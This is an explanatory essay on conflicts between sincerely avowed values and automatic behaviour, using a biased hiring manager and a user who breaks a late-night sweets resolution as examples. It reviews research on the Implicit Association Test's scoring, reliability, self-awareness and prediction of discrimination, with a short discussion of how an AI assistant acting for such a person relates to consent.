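# When automatic behaviour contradicts avowed values: which shows what a person really values, and which should an AI assistant follow?

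## What does it mean for behaviour to contradict an avowed value?

People often state a value sincerely and then act against it without thinking. Psychologists have studied this mismatch since at least 1934, when Richard LaPiere compared what restaurant owners said about serving Chinese customers with how they treated a Chinese patron. Kurdi and Banaji (2022), in *Implicit social cognition*, count his study as a classic of social psychology. Philosophers have approached the same mismatch by asking whether someone who wholeheartedly affirms a claim but lives as though it were false really believes it. Designers of AI assistants now face a practical version of the problem, since an assistant may receive both a user's instructions and a log of the user's behaviour.

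Suppose a manager says, and means it, that an applicant's ethnic group should make no difference to hiring. She has argued the point with colleagues and gets angry when others break the rule. Over several years she reads a thousand applications from each of two groups with equally good records, spending a minute or two on each. She shortlists 300 people from one group and 220 from the other. No single rejection looks wrong, and she could give a reason for each. In a batch of fifty files per group, she would shortlist about fifteen people from one and eleven from the other, a gap that chance could easily produce. Only the full count shows that applicants from the favoured group were 36 per cent more likely to be shortlisted.

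A gap of that size is realistic. *Meta-Analysis of Field Experiments Shows No Change in Racial Discrimination in Hiring* drew on 24 field experiments since 1989 and found that white applicants received on average 36 per cent more callbacks than African Americans, and 24 per cent more than Latinos. These figures measure only what employers did, so they don't show how many of the employers were sincere egalitarians. Philosophers use similar examples. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* (2015), the example is Frank, who believes that women and men are equally suited to careers outside the home, yet might distrust feedback from female co-workers and hire men over equally qualified women.

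Suppose a man who sleeps badly tells his AI assistant on a Sunday afternoon that he has resolved to give up late-night sweets, and asks it to help. At eleven on Monday night he tells it to order ice cream. A month later he has ordered ice cream on 22 nights out of 30, usually the same tub from the same shop, with hardly any thought. In the mornings he is annoyed with himself and says that the resolution stands.

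The manager is unaware of her pattern, which harms the applicants, whereas the user is fully aware of his and is the main person it harms. His behaviour is also a request, because he asks for ice cream from the same assistant he told about his resolution.

### Avowals, attitudes and endorsement

An avowal is a sincere first-person statement of what one believes, wants or values. Listeners ordinarily presume that avowals are true. If a friend says that she is happy, it would be odd to ask for her evidence. Philosophers call this presumption first-person authority. It is much weaker than infallibility, and few if any philosophers now think people are infallible about all their mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) gives the example of Kate, who becomes mistaken about herself when she believes her therapist's false claim that she distrusts her mother.

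The presumption is plausibly weaker for values than for pains. On standard views, beliefs and desires consist at least partly in dispositions to reason, act and feel in certain ways, and brief introspection may not reveal a disposition. The user knows whether he craves ice cream right now, but he may have to observe his own behaviour, much as another person would, to learn whether concern for his health shapes it.

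People also misidentify the causes of their choices. The same entry describes an experiment in which subjects said they preferred one product for its quality, although the products were identical and position had apparently caused the choice. Timothy Wilson, who published that work with Richard Nisbett in 1977, later restricted its conclusion to choices with unconscious causes. So the manager may be quite wrong about why she put a file on the reject pile and still be right about what she is committed to.

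Psychologists use "attitude" to mean a like or dislike. An explicit attitude is the evaluation a person reports when asked directly ("How warmly do you feel toward African Americans?" is one of Kurdi and Banaji's sample questions). An implicit attitude is an evaluation that researchers infer from fast or unintended responses. They do this with indirect measures, which are tasks based on speed, errors or misattributed feelings rather than direct questions. In the best-known indirect measure, the Implicit Association Test (IAT), people sort words or pictures as fast as they can, and researchers compare their speed under two pairings of categories.

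Some researchers apply the word "implicit" to the measure and others to the mental process behind the response. Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021), in *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*, recommend the meaning "indirectly measured", because researchers can agree more easily on whether a measure is direct than on how automatic a response is. *The Four Deadly Sins of Implicit Attitude Research* lists confusing the measure with the thing measured as its first error, and points out that indirect tasks vary considerably and do not all tap automatic processes. "Implicit" also does not have to mean "unconscious". *Pressured to be proud*, a study of attitudes in disadvantaged minorities, endorses the psychologists Gawronski and Corneille's view that no empirical evidence shows implicit measures capturing attitudes of which people are unaware. Researchers can observe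 that someone responds faster to one pairing than to another, but the claim that a separate mental state produced the difference is a disputed hypothesis.

Reflective endorsement means approving of one's own desire or reaction after considering it. At breakfast the user rejects his wish for ice cream, as a smoker may reject his wish for a cigarette. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt held that a person can be alienated from his own desires in this way. Reflection can also support the impulse. If the user thought it over and decided that ice cream at eleven was one of the real pleasures of his life, he would be endorsing the desire, and he should drop the resolution instead.

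### Beliefs, preferences and values

A value is a standing commitment that a person uses to judge her own conduct. It differs from a factual belief, such as "The groups are equally able", which is true or false and which evidence can support or undermine. It also differs from a preference, such as "I want dessert now", which may last ten minutes. This definition is close to that of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022), who says that values refer to desirable goals, transcend specific actions and situations, and serve as standards, among other features. The European Social Survey (2023) lists the same features and names social equality as a value. It contrasts values with attitudes, which usually concern specific actions, objects or situations. Both texts also describe values as beliefs bound up with feeling, so the boundary between values and beliefs is not sharp. The distinction that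 matters here is between values and beliefs about matters of fact.

Behaviour conflicts with each of these in a different way. If the manager treats one group as less able, she acts on an assumption that is inconsistent with her avowed belief. The user's desires for ice cream and for sleep are consistent with each other, but he cannot satisfy both tonight. A person can breach a value and still hold it. The philosopher Akeel Bilgrami, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on self-knowledge, defines a commitment as a state such that, if we failed to live up to it, we should be prepared to criticise ourselves and to try to do better. Bilgrami has beliefs in mind, but the test applies readily to values too. Victoria McGeer similarly argues that ascribing an attitude to oneself commits one to acting in ways that fit it. On her account, the user's Sunday statement was partly an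 undertaking, which he can break on Monday without having misreported himself on Sunday.

Behaviour can still count against an avowal. Suppose someone shows the manager her tally and she shrugs, then shrugs again a year later when the gap is the same. By Bilgrami's test she no longer has the commitment, however warmly she talks about equality. One breach is weak evidence against a value, but the evidence becomes strong after a long run of breaches without self-criticism or any attempt at repair.

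The distinction also limits what much of the psychological evidence can establish. Kurdi and Banaji divide research on social groups into work on attitudes, which are feelings for or against a group, and work on stereotypes, which are beliefs about a group, such as the belief that men are more skilled at surgery than women. Neither is a value in the sense of a standard for one's own conduct. A test result might suggest that the manager has warmer feelings toward one group, or that she associates it with competence. Concluding that she does not value equality takes a further argument.

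Her shortlists alone do not supply that argument, because several causes could produce the same gap. She might simply like members of one group more. She might assume that the others will do worse in the job, though she would reject that assumption if she put it into words. Or she might favour applicants who share her hobbies, and one group might share them more often. Any of these would breach her standard of equal treatment for equal records, but only the assumption about performance contradicts her belief that the groups are equally able.

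### Lies, excuses and changed minds

In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel sets aside lying and wavering, which are less puzzling kinds of mismatch between what people say and what they do. He is interested in people who sincerely reaffirm a claim whenever they think about it, while their automatic reactions, decisions and spontaneous remarks tend to conflict with it. A manager who praised equality only to please the personnel department would not be avowing a value, so her biased shortlists would not contradict anything she held.

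Ignorance of the facts can also explain away a mismatch. In an example Schwitzgebel takes from Gilbert Ryle, someone who believes the ice is thin will tend to warn other skaters, but if he does not see them, his silence is no evidence that he thinks the ice is safe. Similarly, the manager's shortlists would not count against her if faulty software had hidden half the work history of one group, and the user would not have knowingly broken his resolution if the shop had sold him sweetened yoghurt as plain.

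A lack of opportunity is also an excuse. A manager who shortlists nobody from a group because nobody from it applied has not acted against equality. Lack of opportunity can equally make someone seem to live up to a value. If the user goes a week without ice cream in a mountain hut where no shop delivers, that is poor evidence that he is keeping his resolution.

Schwitzgebel insists that such excuses have limits, because with enough of them you could ascribe any disposition to anyone. His rough rule is to reject an excuse that would undermine the usefulness of the generalisation it protects. The manager's tiredness might excuse one bad afternoon. But if she is tired whenever she reads applications, "she treats applicants equally, except when tired" is no use to an applicant.

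According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on implicit bias, Gawronski and colleagues argue that people are typically aware of the content of their biases, but not of where the biases come from or how they affect behaviour. So the manager might notice that she warms to some applicants more quickly without knowing that this affects her shortlist. Her ignorance matters to how much we should blame her, but her behaviour still contradicts her avowed value, because she had the equal records in front of her and treated them unequally.

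A changed mind is the hardest of these to tell apart from a real conflict. If the user tells the assistant on Thursday that he has thought it over and given up the resolution, ordering ice cream that day no longer conflicts with it. But his conduct mostly suggests that he is not changing his mind every night at eleven and changing it back at breakfast. He never withdraws the resolution at night or revisits his reasons for it, and he orders by repeating the last order. He seems to act against his standard without revising it, as someone who had changed his mind would have done, although an observer with only the order log could not tell which had happened.

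### Authoritative for what?

Asking whether a person's avowal or behaviour is authoritative conflates three questions: which better predicts what they will do, which better describes what they value, and which should guide someone acting on their behalf.

Even when we attribute beliefs only to predict behaviour, the right attribution depends on which behaviour we want to predict. Schwitzgebel's character Juliet is a professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent but reacts to her Black students as if this were false. Someone predicting which side she will take in a debate can fairly say that she believes in equality, while a Black student advising another on whether to take her class can fairly say that she doesn't.

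The user's case shows that the three questions are separate. The log is the better predictor of whether he will order tonight. He ordered on 22 nights in 30, so a forecaster with no other information would put the chance at about 73 per cent. His resolution might still better predict other conduct, such as whether he will accept an appointment at a sleep clinic.

The log alone is not enough to describe what he values. His annoyance in the mornings and his renewal of the resolution are both evidence for the avowal. But he may only think he ought to care about his health, since a person can judge something valuable without being much invested in it. How he acts when the resolution becomes easy to keep would help decide between these possibilities. Suppose the assistant offers at noon to switch off food orders after ten. If he accepts, that is good evidence that the resolution expresses something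 he values, but if he declines every such offer for months, the case for the avowal weakens.

Neither answer determines what the assistant should do at five to eleven. A 73 per cent forecast does not justify ordering the ice cream before he asks for it. His valuing sleep does not entitle the assistant to refuse the order either, just as knowing his values well would not entitle a friend to cancel his dinner reservation. It matters whether on Sunday he authorised a reminder or a block, and whether tonight's request withdraws that permission. These are questions about consent, and measuring the strength of his desires more accurately would not settle them.

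In the manager's case, what an assistant should do depends even less on what she really values, because other people have a stake. The applicants have a claim to equal treatment whatever she values. Even if her egalitarianism proved shallow, an assistant screening applications for her would have no better reason to reproduce the gap.

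## What does the Implicit Association Test show about one person?

The manager's shortlists show that she treats the two groups unequally, but not why. The IAT seems useful here because its score does not depend on what she says about herself. Greenwald and colleagues count more than 3,000 peer-reviewed articles that used the test, and for years visitors to a public website, Project Implicit, could take it and receive an assessment of their own bias. Whether one person's score can support such an assessment depends on how precise the score is and what it measures.

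### From key presses to a D score

The manager sits at a computer with one finger on a left key and one on a right key. Faces and words appear one at a time, and she sorts each into its category as fast as she can. Suppose the faces belong to the two ethnic groups in her applicant pool, A (whom she shortlists more often) and B, and the words are plainly good or plainly bad. The standard version of the test has seven blocks and 190 trials.

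| Block | Left key | Right key | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | 20 |
| 2 | good | bad | 20 |
| 3 | A or good | B or bad | 20 |
| 4 | A or good | B or bad | 40 |
| 5 | B | A | 30 |
| 6 | B or good | A or bad | 20 |
| 7 | B or good | A or bad | 40 |

The test is based on the idea that people find it easier to use one key for two categories that they already associate. If the manager associates group A with good things, she should be faster in blocks 3 and 4 than in blocks 6 and 7. Researchers usually give half the participants the two pairings in the opposite order, because the order affects speed. They also lengthened block 5 from 20 trials to 30, which keeps the order effect small.

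Only the four combined blocks count towards the score. Researchers drop responses that take longer than ten seconds, and they discard all data from anyone who answers more than a tenth of the trials in under 300 milliseconds, since they are just pressing keys as fast as they can. If the manager presses the wrong key, the clock keeps running until she presses the right one, so her errors count as slow responses.

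Suppose, to invent some figures, that she averages 760 milliseconds in block 3 and 900 in block 6. The standard deviation of all her responses in those two blocks, which measures how much they vary, is 280. In the longer blocks, 4 and 7, she averages 720 and 840, with a standard deviation of 300. Her D score is the average of the two standardised gaps:

D = ½ × [(900 − 760) / 280 + (840 − 720) / 300] = ½ × (0.50 + 0.40) = 0.45

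The short blocks count as much as the long ones, although they have half as many trials. Researchers originally treated the short blocks as practice and discarded them, but while developing the D score they found that including them gave a better measure.

Dividing by the standard deviation adjusts for a person's general pace. A slower colleague who averaged 1,520 and 1,800 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 560, would also get 0.50 for that pair of blocks, although her gap is twice as long. The standard deviation covers both blocks together, so the gap adds to it. If the manager's responses within each block all took the same time, the gap would be the only source of variation. The standard deviation would then be about half the gap, and D would be about 2, the top of the scale.

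D compares two groups, so the manager could score 0.45 while liking both or disliking both. Poor materials can also distort the comparison. Greenwald and colleagues warn that a category of wholly unfamiliar items will look disliked simply because people sort such items slowly. If the test used names and the manager had rarely seen those from group B, she might get a positive score for that reason alone.

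Researchers also dispute whether a score of zero means having no preference. Blanton and colleagues argued in 2015 that the neutral point on the race test is about half a standard deviation above zero. If scores across people have a standard deviation of 0.40, the neutral point is a D of 0.20, which would reduce the manager's apparent preference by nearly half. In reply, Greenwald and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 36 studies with 9,808 participants, which tested a theory of how associations fit together. The theory predicts, for example, that a woman who identifies strongly with women and associates women with family will also associate herself with family. It also predicts that a certain regression line will pass through zero if the zero points are right, and the line came within 0.005 of zero. This is good evidence for the usual zero point if one accepts the theory.

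### How precise is one score?

Test-retest reliability is the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions. A correlation of 1 means everyone keeps their place in the ranking, and 0 means the first score doesn't help predict the second. Greenwald and Lai (2020), in a review also titled *Implicit Social Cognition*, pooled 58 such correlations for the IAT and found an average of 0.50. They also pooled 257 estimates of internal consistency, which is the agreement between scores from different parts of the same sitting, and found an average of 0.80.

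Together these figures give a rough breakdown of the variance in people's scores. About half is stable from one occasion to the next. Another 30 per cent is consistent within a sitting but does not carry over to the next, and the remaining 20 per cent is noise from trial to trial.

The uncertainty in the manager's score can be estimated with the standard error of measurement, which Cummins and Hussey (2026), in *The individual-level precision of implicit measures*, define as the standard deviation of scores across people times √(1 − reliability). If, for illustration, the standard deviation is 0.40 and the reliability is 0.5, the error is 0.40 × √0.5, or about 0.28. A 95 per cent band extends 1.96 times that far on either side of her score of 0.45, from about −0.10 to 1.00. Project Implicit used to describe 0.15 as a weak bias, 0.35 as moderate and 0.65 as strong, so her band covers everything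 from a faint preference for group B to a very strong preference for group A.

Cummins and Hussey preferred a method that does not assume everyone's score is equally precise. For each participant, they drew 2,000 random resamples of the trials from a single sitting and measured how much the score varied. For a race IAT score of 0.35, the 95 per cent interval ran from 0.02 to 0.68. For a score of zero, it ran from −0.38 to 0.38. The website would have told someone with that score that she had no bias, but she might have had a moderate bias in either direction.

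These intervals are narrower than the illustrative band because resampling one sitting doesn't capture how a person's score varies from day to day. The breakdown above gives nearly the same width: if only the 20 per cent of variance due to trial noise counts as error, the error is 0.40 × √0.2, or 0.18, and the band around the manager's score runs from about 0.10 to 0.80. She can be fairly confident that she was faster with one pairing that afternoon, but much less confident that she would be faster with it next month.

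The IAT was the most precise of the six indirect measures that Cummins and Hussey compared. Project Implicit has since changed its feedback, which Cummins and Hussey welcome. Greenwald, who led the team that created the test, and his co-authors defend it, but they also say that a reliability of 0.50 does not justify treating one score as an accurate diagnosis of an individual's attitude.

Their remedy is to repeat the test, as doctors repeat blood pressure readings. In one dataset, the average of eight IATs taken over two years had a reliability of 0.89. The standard formula for combining repeated measurements gives the same figure if a single test has a reliability of 0.5, since (8 × 0.5) / (1 + 7 × 0.5) = 0.89. If the manager averaged 0.45 over eight sittings, her error would fall from 0.28 to 0.28/√8, or about 0.10, and the band would run from roughly 0.25 to 0.65. In *Individual Differences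 in Implicit Bias Can Be Measured Reliably*, Carpenter, Goedderz and Lai had 960 people take the test several times. Averaging each person's scores roughly doubled the variance the scores shared with explicit attitudes.

Averaging over many people also reduces error. With a standard deviation of 0.40, the average score of a thousand managers has a standard error of only 0.013. Researchers can therefore use the test to compare groups, even though it is a poor guide to any one member. Similarly, the manager's pattern showed only when all her shortlists were counted.

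### What does the score measure?

Even if the manager's D score never changed, it could reflect her own lasting attitude, her knowledge of associations that are common in her culture, the situation in which she took the test, or her skill at this kind of sorting task. These can all contribute at once, so the evidence is mostly about how much each contributes.

Some of the best evidence that the test reflects something lasting about a person comes from one of its severe critics. In *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, Schimmack (2021) draws on a study of more than 3,000 medical students who took the race IAT three times in six years. Scores from the first and second tests correlated at 0.37, scores from the second and third at 0.40, and scores from the first and third also at 0.40. If the students' attitudes had been drifting, the correlation between the first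 and third tests should have been the lowest, because those tests were the furthest apart. Some personal characteristic that affects the score evidently lasted for six years.

Schimmack doubts that this characteristic is a second, hidden attitude. In Vianello and Bar-Anan's data, which he discusses, IAT scores correlated with self-ratings at 0.31 for race, 0.63 for political orientation and 0.13 for self-esteem. He thinks that both methods measure mostly the same attitude and that the IAT does so with more error. On his view, the manager's 0.45 is a noisy measure of an attitude she could have reported on a questionnaire. Vianello and Bar-Anan fitted a different statistical model that kept separate implicit and explicit factors, but for politics the two factors still correlated at about 0.9.

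The manager might also be faster with the pairing of group B and bad things because she knows her society associates them, without sharing the association herself. Olson and Fazio raised this possibility in 2004 and designed a version of the test with the labels "I like" and "I don't like" in place of "pleasant" and "unpleasant", to draw out people's own evaluations. Greenwald and Lai describe a large test of the possibility by Nosek and Hansen, who asked over 100,000 people about 95 topics. Participants judged the attitudes of the average person, of most people and of their culture. Those judgements did not predict their IAT scores, and their own stated attitudes predicted the scores better.

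This counts against the view that people's scores differ because they have different beliefs about what others think. It is weaker evidence about why the average score is above zero. If everyone in a society has absorbed the same association, everyone's score will rise by a similar amount, and a correlation cannot detect an increase that everyone shares. So culture could explain much of the average even if personal attitudes explain why one person scores higher than another. Nosek and Hansen themselves concluded that experience of one's culture was the most likely source of the associations. But an association that the manager learned from her culture may still be hers, just as her native language is, and the psychologist Mahzarin Banaji has called it artificial to separate a person's own associations from those of her culture.

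In 2017, Payne and colleagues proposed that "most of the systematic variance in implicit bias is situational", an account known as the "bias of crowds". The situation may be a brief encounter or a whole period of living in some place. Their main evidence was that individuals' scores are unstable, yet the ranking of US states by white respondents' average race IAT score barely changed over ten years. If the places where people live keep prompting the same associations, the residents' average will be steady even though each resident's score changes.

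Averages would also be stable if individuals had lasting attitudes that the test measured badly. In an average over 10,000 people, random errors of 0.28 shrink to about 0.003. State averages would then be steady whatever caused the errors, so they can't be used to choose between the two explanations. The timing of tests is more informative, because if circumstances at the time of testing mattered a great deal, two tests on the same day should agree better than two tests years apart. Greenwald and colleagues report that retest correlations at the longest intervals were about as high as those within two days. Schimmack adds that among the medical students, IAT scores and explicit ratings from the same occasion correlated at 0.19 or 0.20, barely more than those from different years.

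Something does change between sittings, though, because the 30 per cent of variance that is consistent within one sitting does not carry over to the next. Greenwald and Lai object that Payne and colleagues had not yet found a way to identify the situational causes. Tiredness or a different approach to the task might explain some of the change even if the manager's attitude stayed the same.

A real momentary effect on IAT scores is more plausible when the test measures desires. Koranyi and colleagues built an IAT with the labels "I want" and "I do not want", and made participants thirsty beforehand by having them eat at least eight salty crackers in two minutes. The man who has resolved to give up late-night sweets might well score differently on a sweets version of this test after breakfast than at eleven at night. Both scores could accurately measure his desire at the time without showing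 what he wants on reflection.

The remaining possibility is skill at the task. Elder, Wilson and Calanchini (2024) examined it by modelling the separate processes behind people's right and wrong answers on the race IAT. Their main model estimates how probable each of four processes is for each person. Suppose "white" shares a key with "bad" and a white face appears. The participant may detect the correct key, and an association between "white" and "good" may pull her towards the other key. If both happen, she may or may not overcome the association, and if neither happens, she guesses. Elder and colleagues applied the model to six datasets, with 2,036 people who had taken the test twice, at intervals from a few minutes to two years.

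Detection was the most consistent process between the two tests, at 0.52 on a scale that works much like a correlation. The association between white and good reached 0.32, overcoming bias 0.16, the association between Black and bad 0.10, and guessing about zero. A second, simpler model gave a similar pattern. So detection, which concerns accuracy and which other research has linked to working memory and task-switching, looked more stable than most of the processes that concern the groups, although the difference between detection and the white-good association was not statistically clear.

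Elder and colleagues leave open whether the associations really fluctuate or the model just measures them poorly. Their largest dataset, with 1,240 people, suggests that they fluctuate, because the model recovered the associations well from simulated answers, yet consistency between the two tests was only 0.10 to 0.14. Such low consistency is hard to reconcile with a lasting attitude. It is just as hard to explain by the social situation, because participants took both tests in a single browser session, so their surroundings probably hardly changed. The results also don't apply directly to the D score, because the models use only errors and D depends mainly on speed. Greenwald and Lai say that D is less sensitive than the original scoring method to differences in general speed and mental control, though they don't claim that it is unaffected by them.

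One way to separate an attitude from a knack for the IAT is to measure the same attitude with a different task. In evaluative priming, a face flashes up just before a word, and researchers record how much the face speeds or slows the person's judgement that the word is good or bad. If both tasks measured an implicit attitude, they should agree with each other better than either agrees with self-report. Schimmack shows that they do not:

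| Topic | IAT and evaluative priming | IAT and self-rating | Priming and self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Political orientation | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Self-esteem | 0.02 | 0.13 | −0.05 |

Unreliable tests cannot correlate strongly even when they measure the same thing. Greenwald and Lai put the retest reliability of evaluative priming at 0.26. Two tests with reliabilities of 0.50 and 0.26 that measured the same lasting trait would correlate at no more than √(0.50 × 0.26), or about 0.36. The correlation of 0.24 for race is fairly high given that maximum, but the 0.02 for self-esteem is very low even by that standard. Cummins and Hussey think researchers have wrongly assumed that different tasks measure one thing because the tasks share the name "implicit measures".

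The manager's score still partly reflects something lasting about her. IAT scores track people's own stated attitudes better than their beliefs about others, which suggests that the lasting part includes an attitude of hers. But any one score reflects temporary influences about as much as it reflects that attitude, and probably also some skill at the task. The score also doesn't show why her shortlists are unequal. That would require evidence that IAT scores are related to differences in behaviour, which is a separate and heavily disputed question.

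### Can people predict their own scores?

Many psychologists have described implicit attitudes as hidden from the people who have them. If they are right, the manager could sincerely avow equality and still have an implicit attitude that she cannot notice. Gawronski (2019) points out that claims of unawareness often rest on a weak inference. The IAT does not require people to be aware of the attitude it measures, and researchers infer from this that people are unaware of it. But a nurse can take a patient's temperature without asking whether he feels hot, and the patient may well know that he does.

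In 2014 Hahn and colleagues tested the claim by asking people to predict their results. According to Greenwald and Lai, participants learned how the IAT works, practised on two unrelated versions, and then predicted their scores on five tests they had not yet taken. These tests compared Black, Latino and Asian people with white people, celebrities with ordinary people, and children with adults. To a considerable extent, people's predictions followed the same pattern as their own scores across the five tests.

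The finding has held up in replications, though most strongly in those by one research group. Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn, in *Awareness of implicit attitudes revisited*, combined 17 exact replications, all run by the original author or under his close supervision. After correction, the average correlation within a person was 0.56, with 0.61 in laboratory studies and 0.37 online. Morris and Kurdi, in *Awareness of implicit attitudes*, ran a similar study online with a more varied group of adults and also found a considerably smaller effect than the original.

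People can predict their scores accurately without looking inward. A participant might guess her scores from knowing that she feels warmly towards children, or that most people in her society favour celebrities. Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris (2024), in *Awareness of Experimentally Created Implicit Attitudes*, tried to remove such clues. In four studies with 4,448 people, they created new attitudes in the laboratory and arranged for the implicit and explicit attitudes to move in opposite directions. People's predictions were then either unrelated to their implicit attitudes or accurate only for people whose two attitudes happened to agree. In a related preprint, *Awareness of implicit attitudes reexamined*, the standardised effect linking prediction to result was 0.38 where the two attitudes agreed and 0.11 where they diverged.

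Kurdi and colleagues conclude that implicit attitudes are largely unconscious and that people infer them from other things they know. This contradicts Gawronski and Corneille's view that there is no evidence of such unawareness. A defender of introspection could reply that an attitude formed minutes ago may not yet cause a reaction strong enough to notice, whereas the manager has had decades to notice how she reacts to groups A and B. The experiments do not rule that out, but they suggest that she may be inferring her implicit attitudes from her explicit ones. If so, she will misjudge her implicit attitudes when the two differ. Other evidence, such as which applicants she warms to first, would be a better guide.

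She could also be right about her own reactions and wrong about how they compare with other people's. Hahn separates these two kinds of self-awareness in a project summary from the German Research Foundation (DFG). Someone may correctly report that she reacts more warmly to one group than to another without knowing whether the difference is larger than average. Gödderz (2023) found that people who correctly predicted the pattern of their results tended to underestimate how biased the results would be, and that many were surprised by them. So the manager might sincerely say that she has "a slight preference" and then find that the website describes it as a strong one.

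Trying to predict a score can change what people say about themselves. In the six studies in *Facing one's implicit biases*, Hahn and Gawronski had participants look at pictures of members of minority groups and predict their IAT responses to them. In the studies that measured this change, participants who had made predictions were more willing to acknowledge that they were racially biased, and their explicit preferences moved closer to their implicit ones. The manager might therefore learn something from trying to predict her result, even if she could learn little from a single D score.

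## Do implicit measures predict behaviour better than what people say?

Indirect measures became popular partly because psychologists had stopped trusting questionnaires about prejudice. Morehouse and Banaji (2024), in *The Science of Implicit Race Bias*, explain that researchers were puzzled that white Americans expressed much less hostility towards Black Americans in surveys by the 1980s, while wide racial inequality remained in housing, employment, health care and policing. If people were hiding their prejudice, or were unaware of it, a test that never asked them about it might predict discrimination where a questionnaire failed. The manager, for example, would report no preference on a questionnaire, which would wrongly predict equal shortlists.

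A test could improve on self-report in two ways. It could have higher predictive validity, meaning that its scores correlate more strongly with behaviour. Or it could have incremental validity, meaning that adding its scores to self-reports improves the prediction. A test that predicts poorly by itself can still improve the prediction if it picks up what people leave out of their answers.

### The early case for the test

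In *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (2009), Greenwald and three colleagues pooled 122 research reports, with 184 samples and 14,900 participants, on topics from race to elections and shopping. IAT scores correlated with behaviour, judgements and bodily reactions at 0.274 on average. Self-reports, which 156 of the samples included, correlated more strongly, at 0.361. Squaring these correlations shows that the IAT accounted for about 7.5 per cent of the differences between people in these outcomes, and self-reports for about 13 per cent.

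Race was an exception. In 32 samples about behaviour between Black and white people, the IAT correlated with behaviour at about 0.24 and self-report at about 0.12, so the IAT explained 5.6 per cent of the variance in behaviour and self-report 1.4 per cent. Greenwald and colleagues suggested this was because people may adjust their answers on sensitive topics to make a good impression. Across all topics, the two measures together predicted behaviour better than either did alone.

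Another result fits this explanation less well. The IAT and self-reports both predicted behaviour best in samples where they agreed with each other, so the IAT did best where asking people would also have worked.

In *Strong Claims and Weak Evidence*, also from 2009, Hart Blanton and colleagues reanalysed data from two influential studies. In the first, from 2001, white students talked with a white and a Black experimenter, and observers rated the students' behaviour. In the second, from 2005, participants evaluated job applicants. In both, adding race IAT scores reduced prediction error only very slightly, and the results depended on outliers, the statistical method or how far the raters agreed. In the 2001 data, the students seemed on the whole to have treated the Black experimenter better than the white one.

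Even if IAT scores did correlate with behaviour, most students in both the high-scoring and low-scoring groups may still have favoured the Black experimenter. The correlation would mean only that students with higher scores tended to be less friendly to the Black experimenter than students with lower scores were. It wouldn't show how many students discriminated, or against whom.

### Why the estimates fell

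The meta-analysis by Oswald and colleagues (2013), *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, covered only race and ethnicity. It examined six kinds of outcome, including how people treated someone in person, which policies they preferred and their brain activity. The IAT's average correlation with these outcomes was about 0.15, which means it explained about 2 per cent of the variance. The test predicted every outcome except brain activity poorly, and it did no better than simple questionnaires.

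Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek replied in 2015 that the two reviews differed mainly in which results they counted. The 2009 review included only results where its authors expected a positive correlation, while Oswald and colleagues also included many where no theory predicted one. The narrower selection makes sense for testing a theory. But Oswald and colleagues' lower figure is the better guide if you want to use a score to forecast how someone treats people in general, because that requires the other results too.

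In 2019 Benedek Kurdi and colleagues, including Greenwald and Banaji, published a far larger meta-analysis, *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior*, covering 217 research reports and 36,071 participants. The average correlation between IAT scores and behaviour was about 0.10, which means IAT scores accounted for about 1 per cent of the variance in behaviour. With self-report held constant, a difference of one standard deviation in IAT score predicted a difference of 0.14 standard deviations in behaviour. The figure for self-report, with IAT score held constant, was 0.11.

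Results varied widely around the average. The correlation averaged 0.37 in studies with several good design features, such as a standard IAT, a close match between the test and the behaviour, and a comparison of how people treated both groups. It averaged 0.02 in studies that scored low on those features. Defenders of the test can reasonably argue that poor designs lowered the overall average, but the higher figure is based on only 13 results and the lower one on six.

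Kurdi and his co-authors also found that the IAT predicted behaviour that people hardly control, such as eye contact, about as well as it predicted deliberate choices. Many theorists had expected it to predict the less controlled behaviour better, because they regarded implicit attitudes as automatic.

Small samples may explain part of the fall from 0.27 to 0.10. The samples in the 2009 review averaged 81 people. If the true correlation is 0.10, a study of that size has about one chance in seven of finding a statistically significant correlation. To be significant, the correlation in the sample has to reach about 0.22, more than twice the true value. So if journals prefer significant results, the published estimates will be too high.

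Later studies have been much larger, but often with weaker outcome measures. *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* (Axt, Buttrick and Feng, 2023) analysed data from 120,882 volunteers on ten topics and 250 outcomes. The best predictor was the single-category IAT, which shows faces from only one group. It seemed to do better than the standard IAT because feelings about the non-stigmatised group diluted the standard score. A test of the manager's feelings about group B alone might therefore be more informative than her D score. However, the outcomes were all self-reports, such as support for a policy or how people expected to react to someone. The manager would expect to treat applicants equally, so a test that predicted her expectations would have missed the problem.

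### The 2026 adversarial collaboration

*On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (Axt, Connor and colleagues, 2026) reports an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design and run a study together. The team included Gregory Mitchell and Philip Tetlock, who had worked on the 2013 meta-analysis, and Eric Uhlmann, who had worked on the 2009 one. They studied 2,114 white Americans, enough to detect a correlation of 0.10 almost every time.

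The researchers used four indirect measures, four questionnaires and four behavioural tasks, one of which tested how far participants would trust a partner with money. The indirect measures were the standard IAT, the single-category IAT, evaluative priming and the affect misattribution procedure. In the last of these, a face appears briefly before an unfamiliar symbol, and participants judge how pleasant the symbol is. If they like it less after Black faces, researchers infer that feelings about the faces affected how they judged the symbol.

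The analysis used structural equation modelling. Any task score mixes what researchers want to measure with noise and quirks of the task. If four tasks reflect one underlying tendency, their scores will correlate, and the model uses those correlations to estimate how strongly each task reflects the tendency, which is called the task's loading. The researchers can then relate the estimated tendencies to each other instead of using the raw scores. The three tendencies here were an implicit attitude, an explicit attitude and a tendency to discriminate. The collaborators also ran a multiverse analysis, repeating the analysis under many reasonable combinations of choices to see whether the answer depended on any of them.

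In this model, self-report explained about 45 per cent of the variance in discrimination, and the indirect measures explained about a further 2.5 per cent. This partly supports both sides of the old dispute, because the indirect measures added some predictive power, but what people said about their own racial attitudes predicted their behaviour far better.

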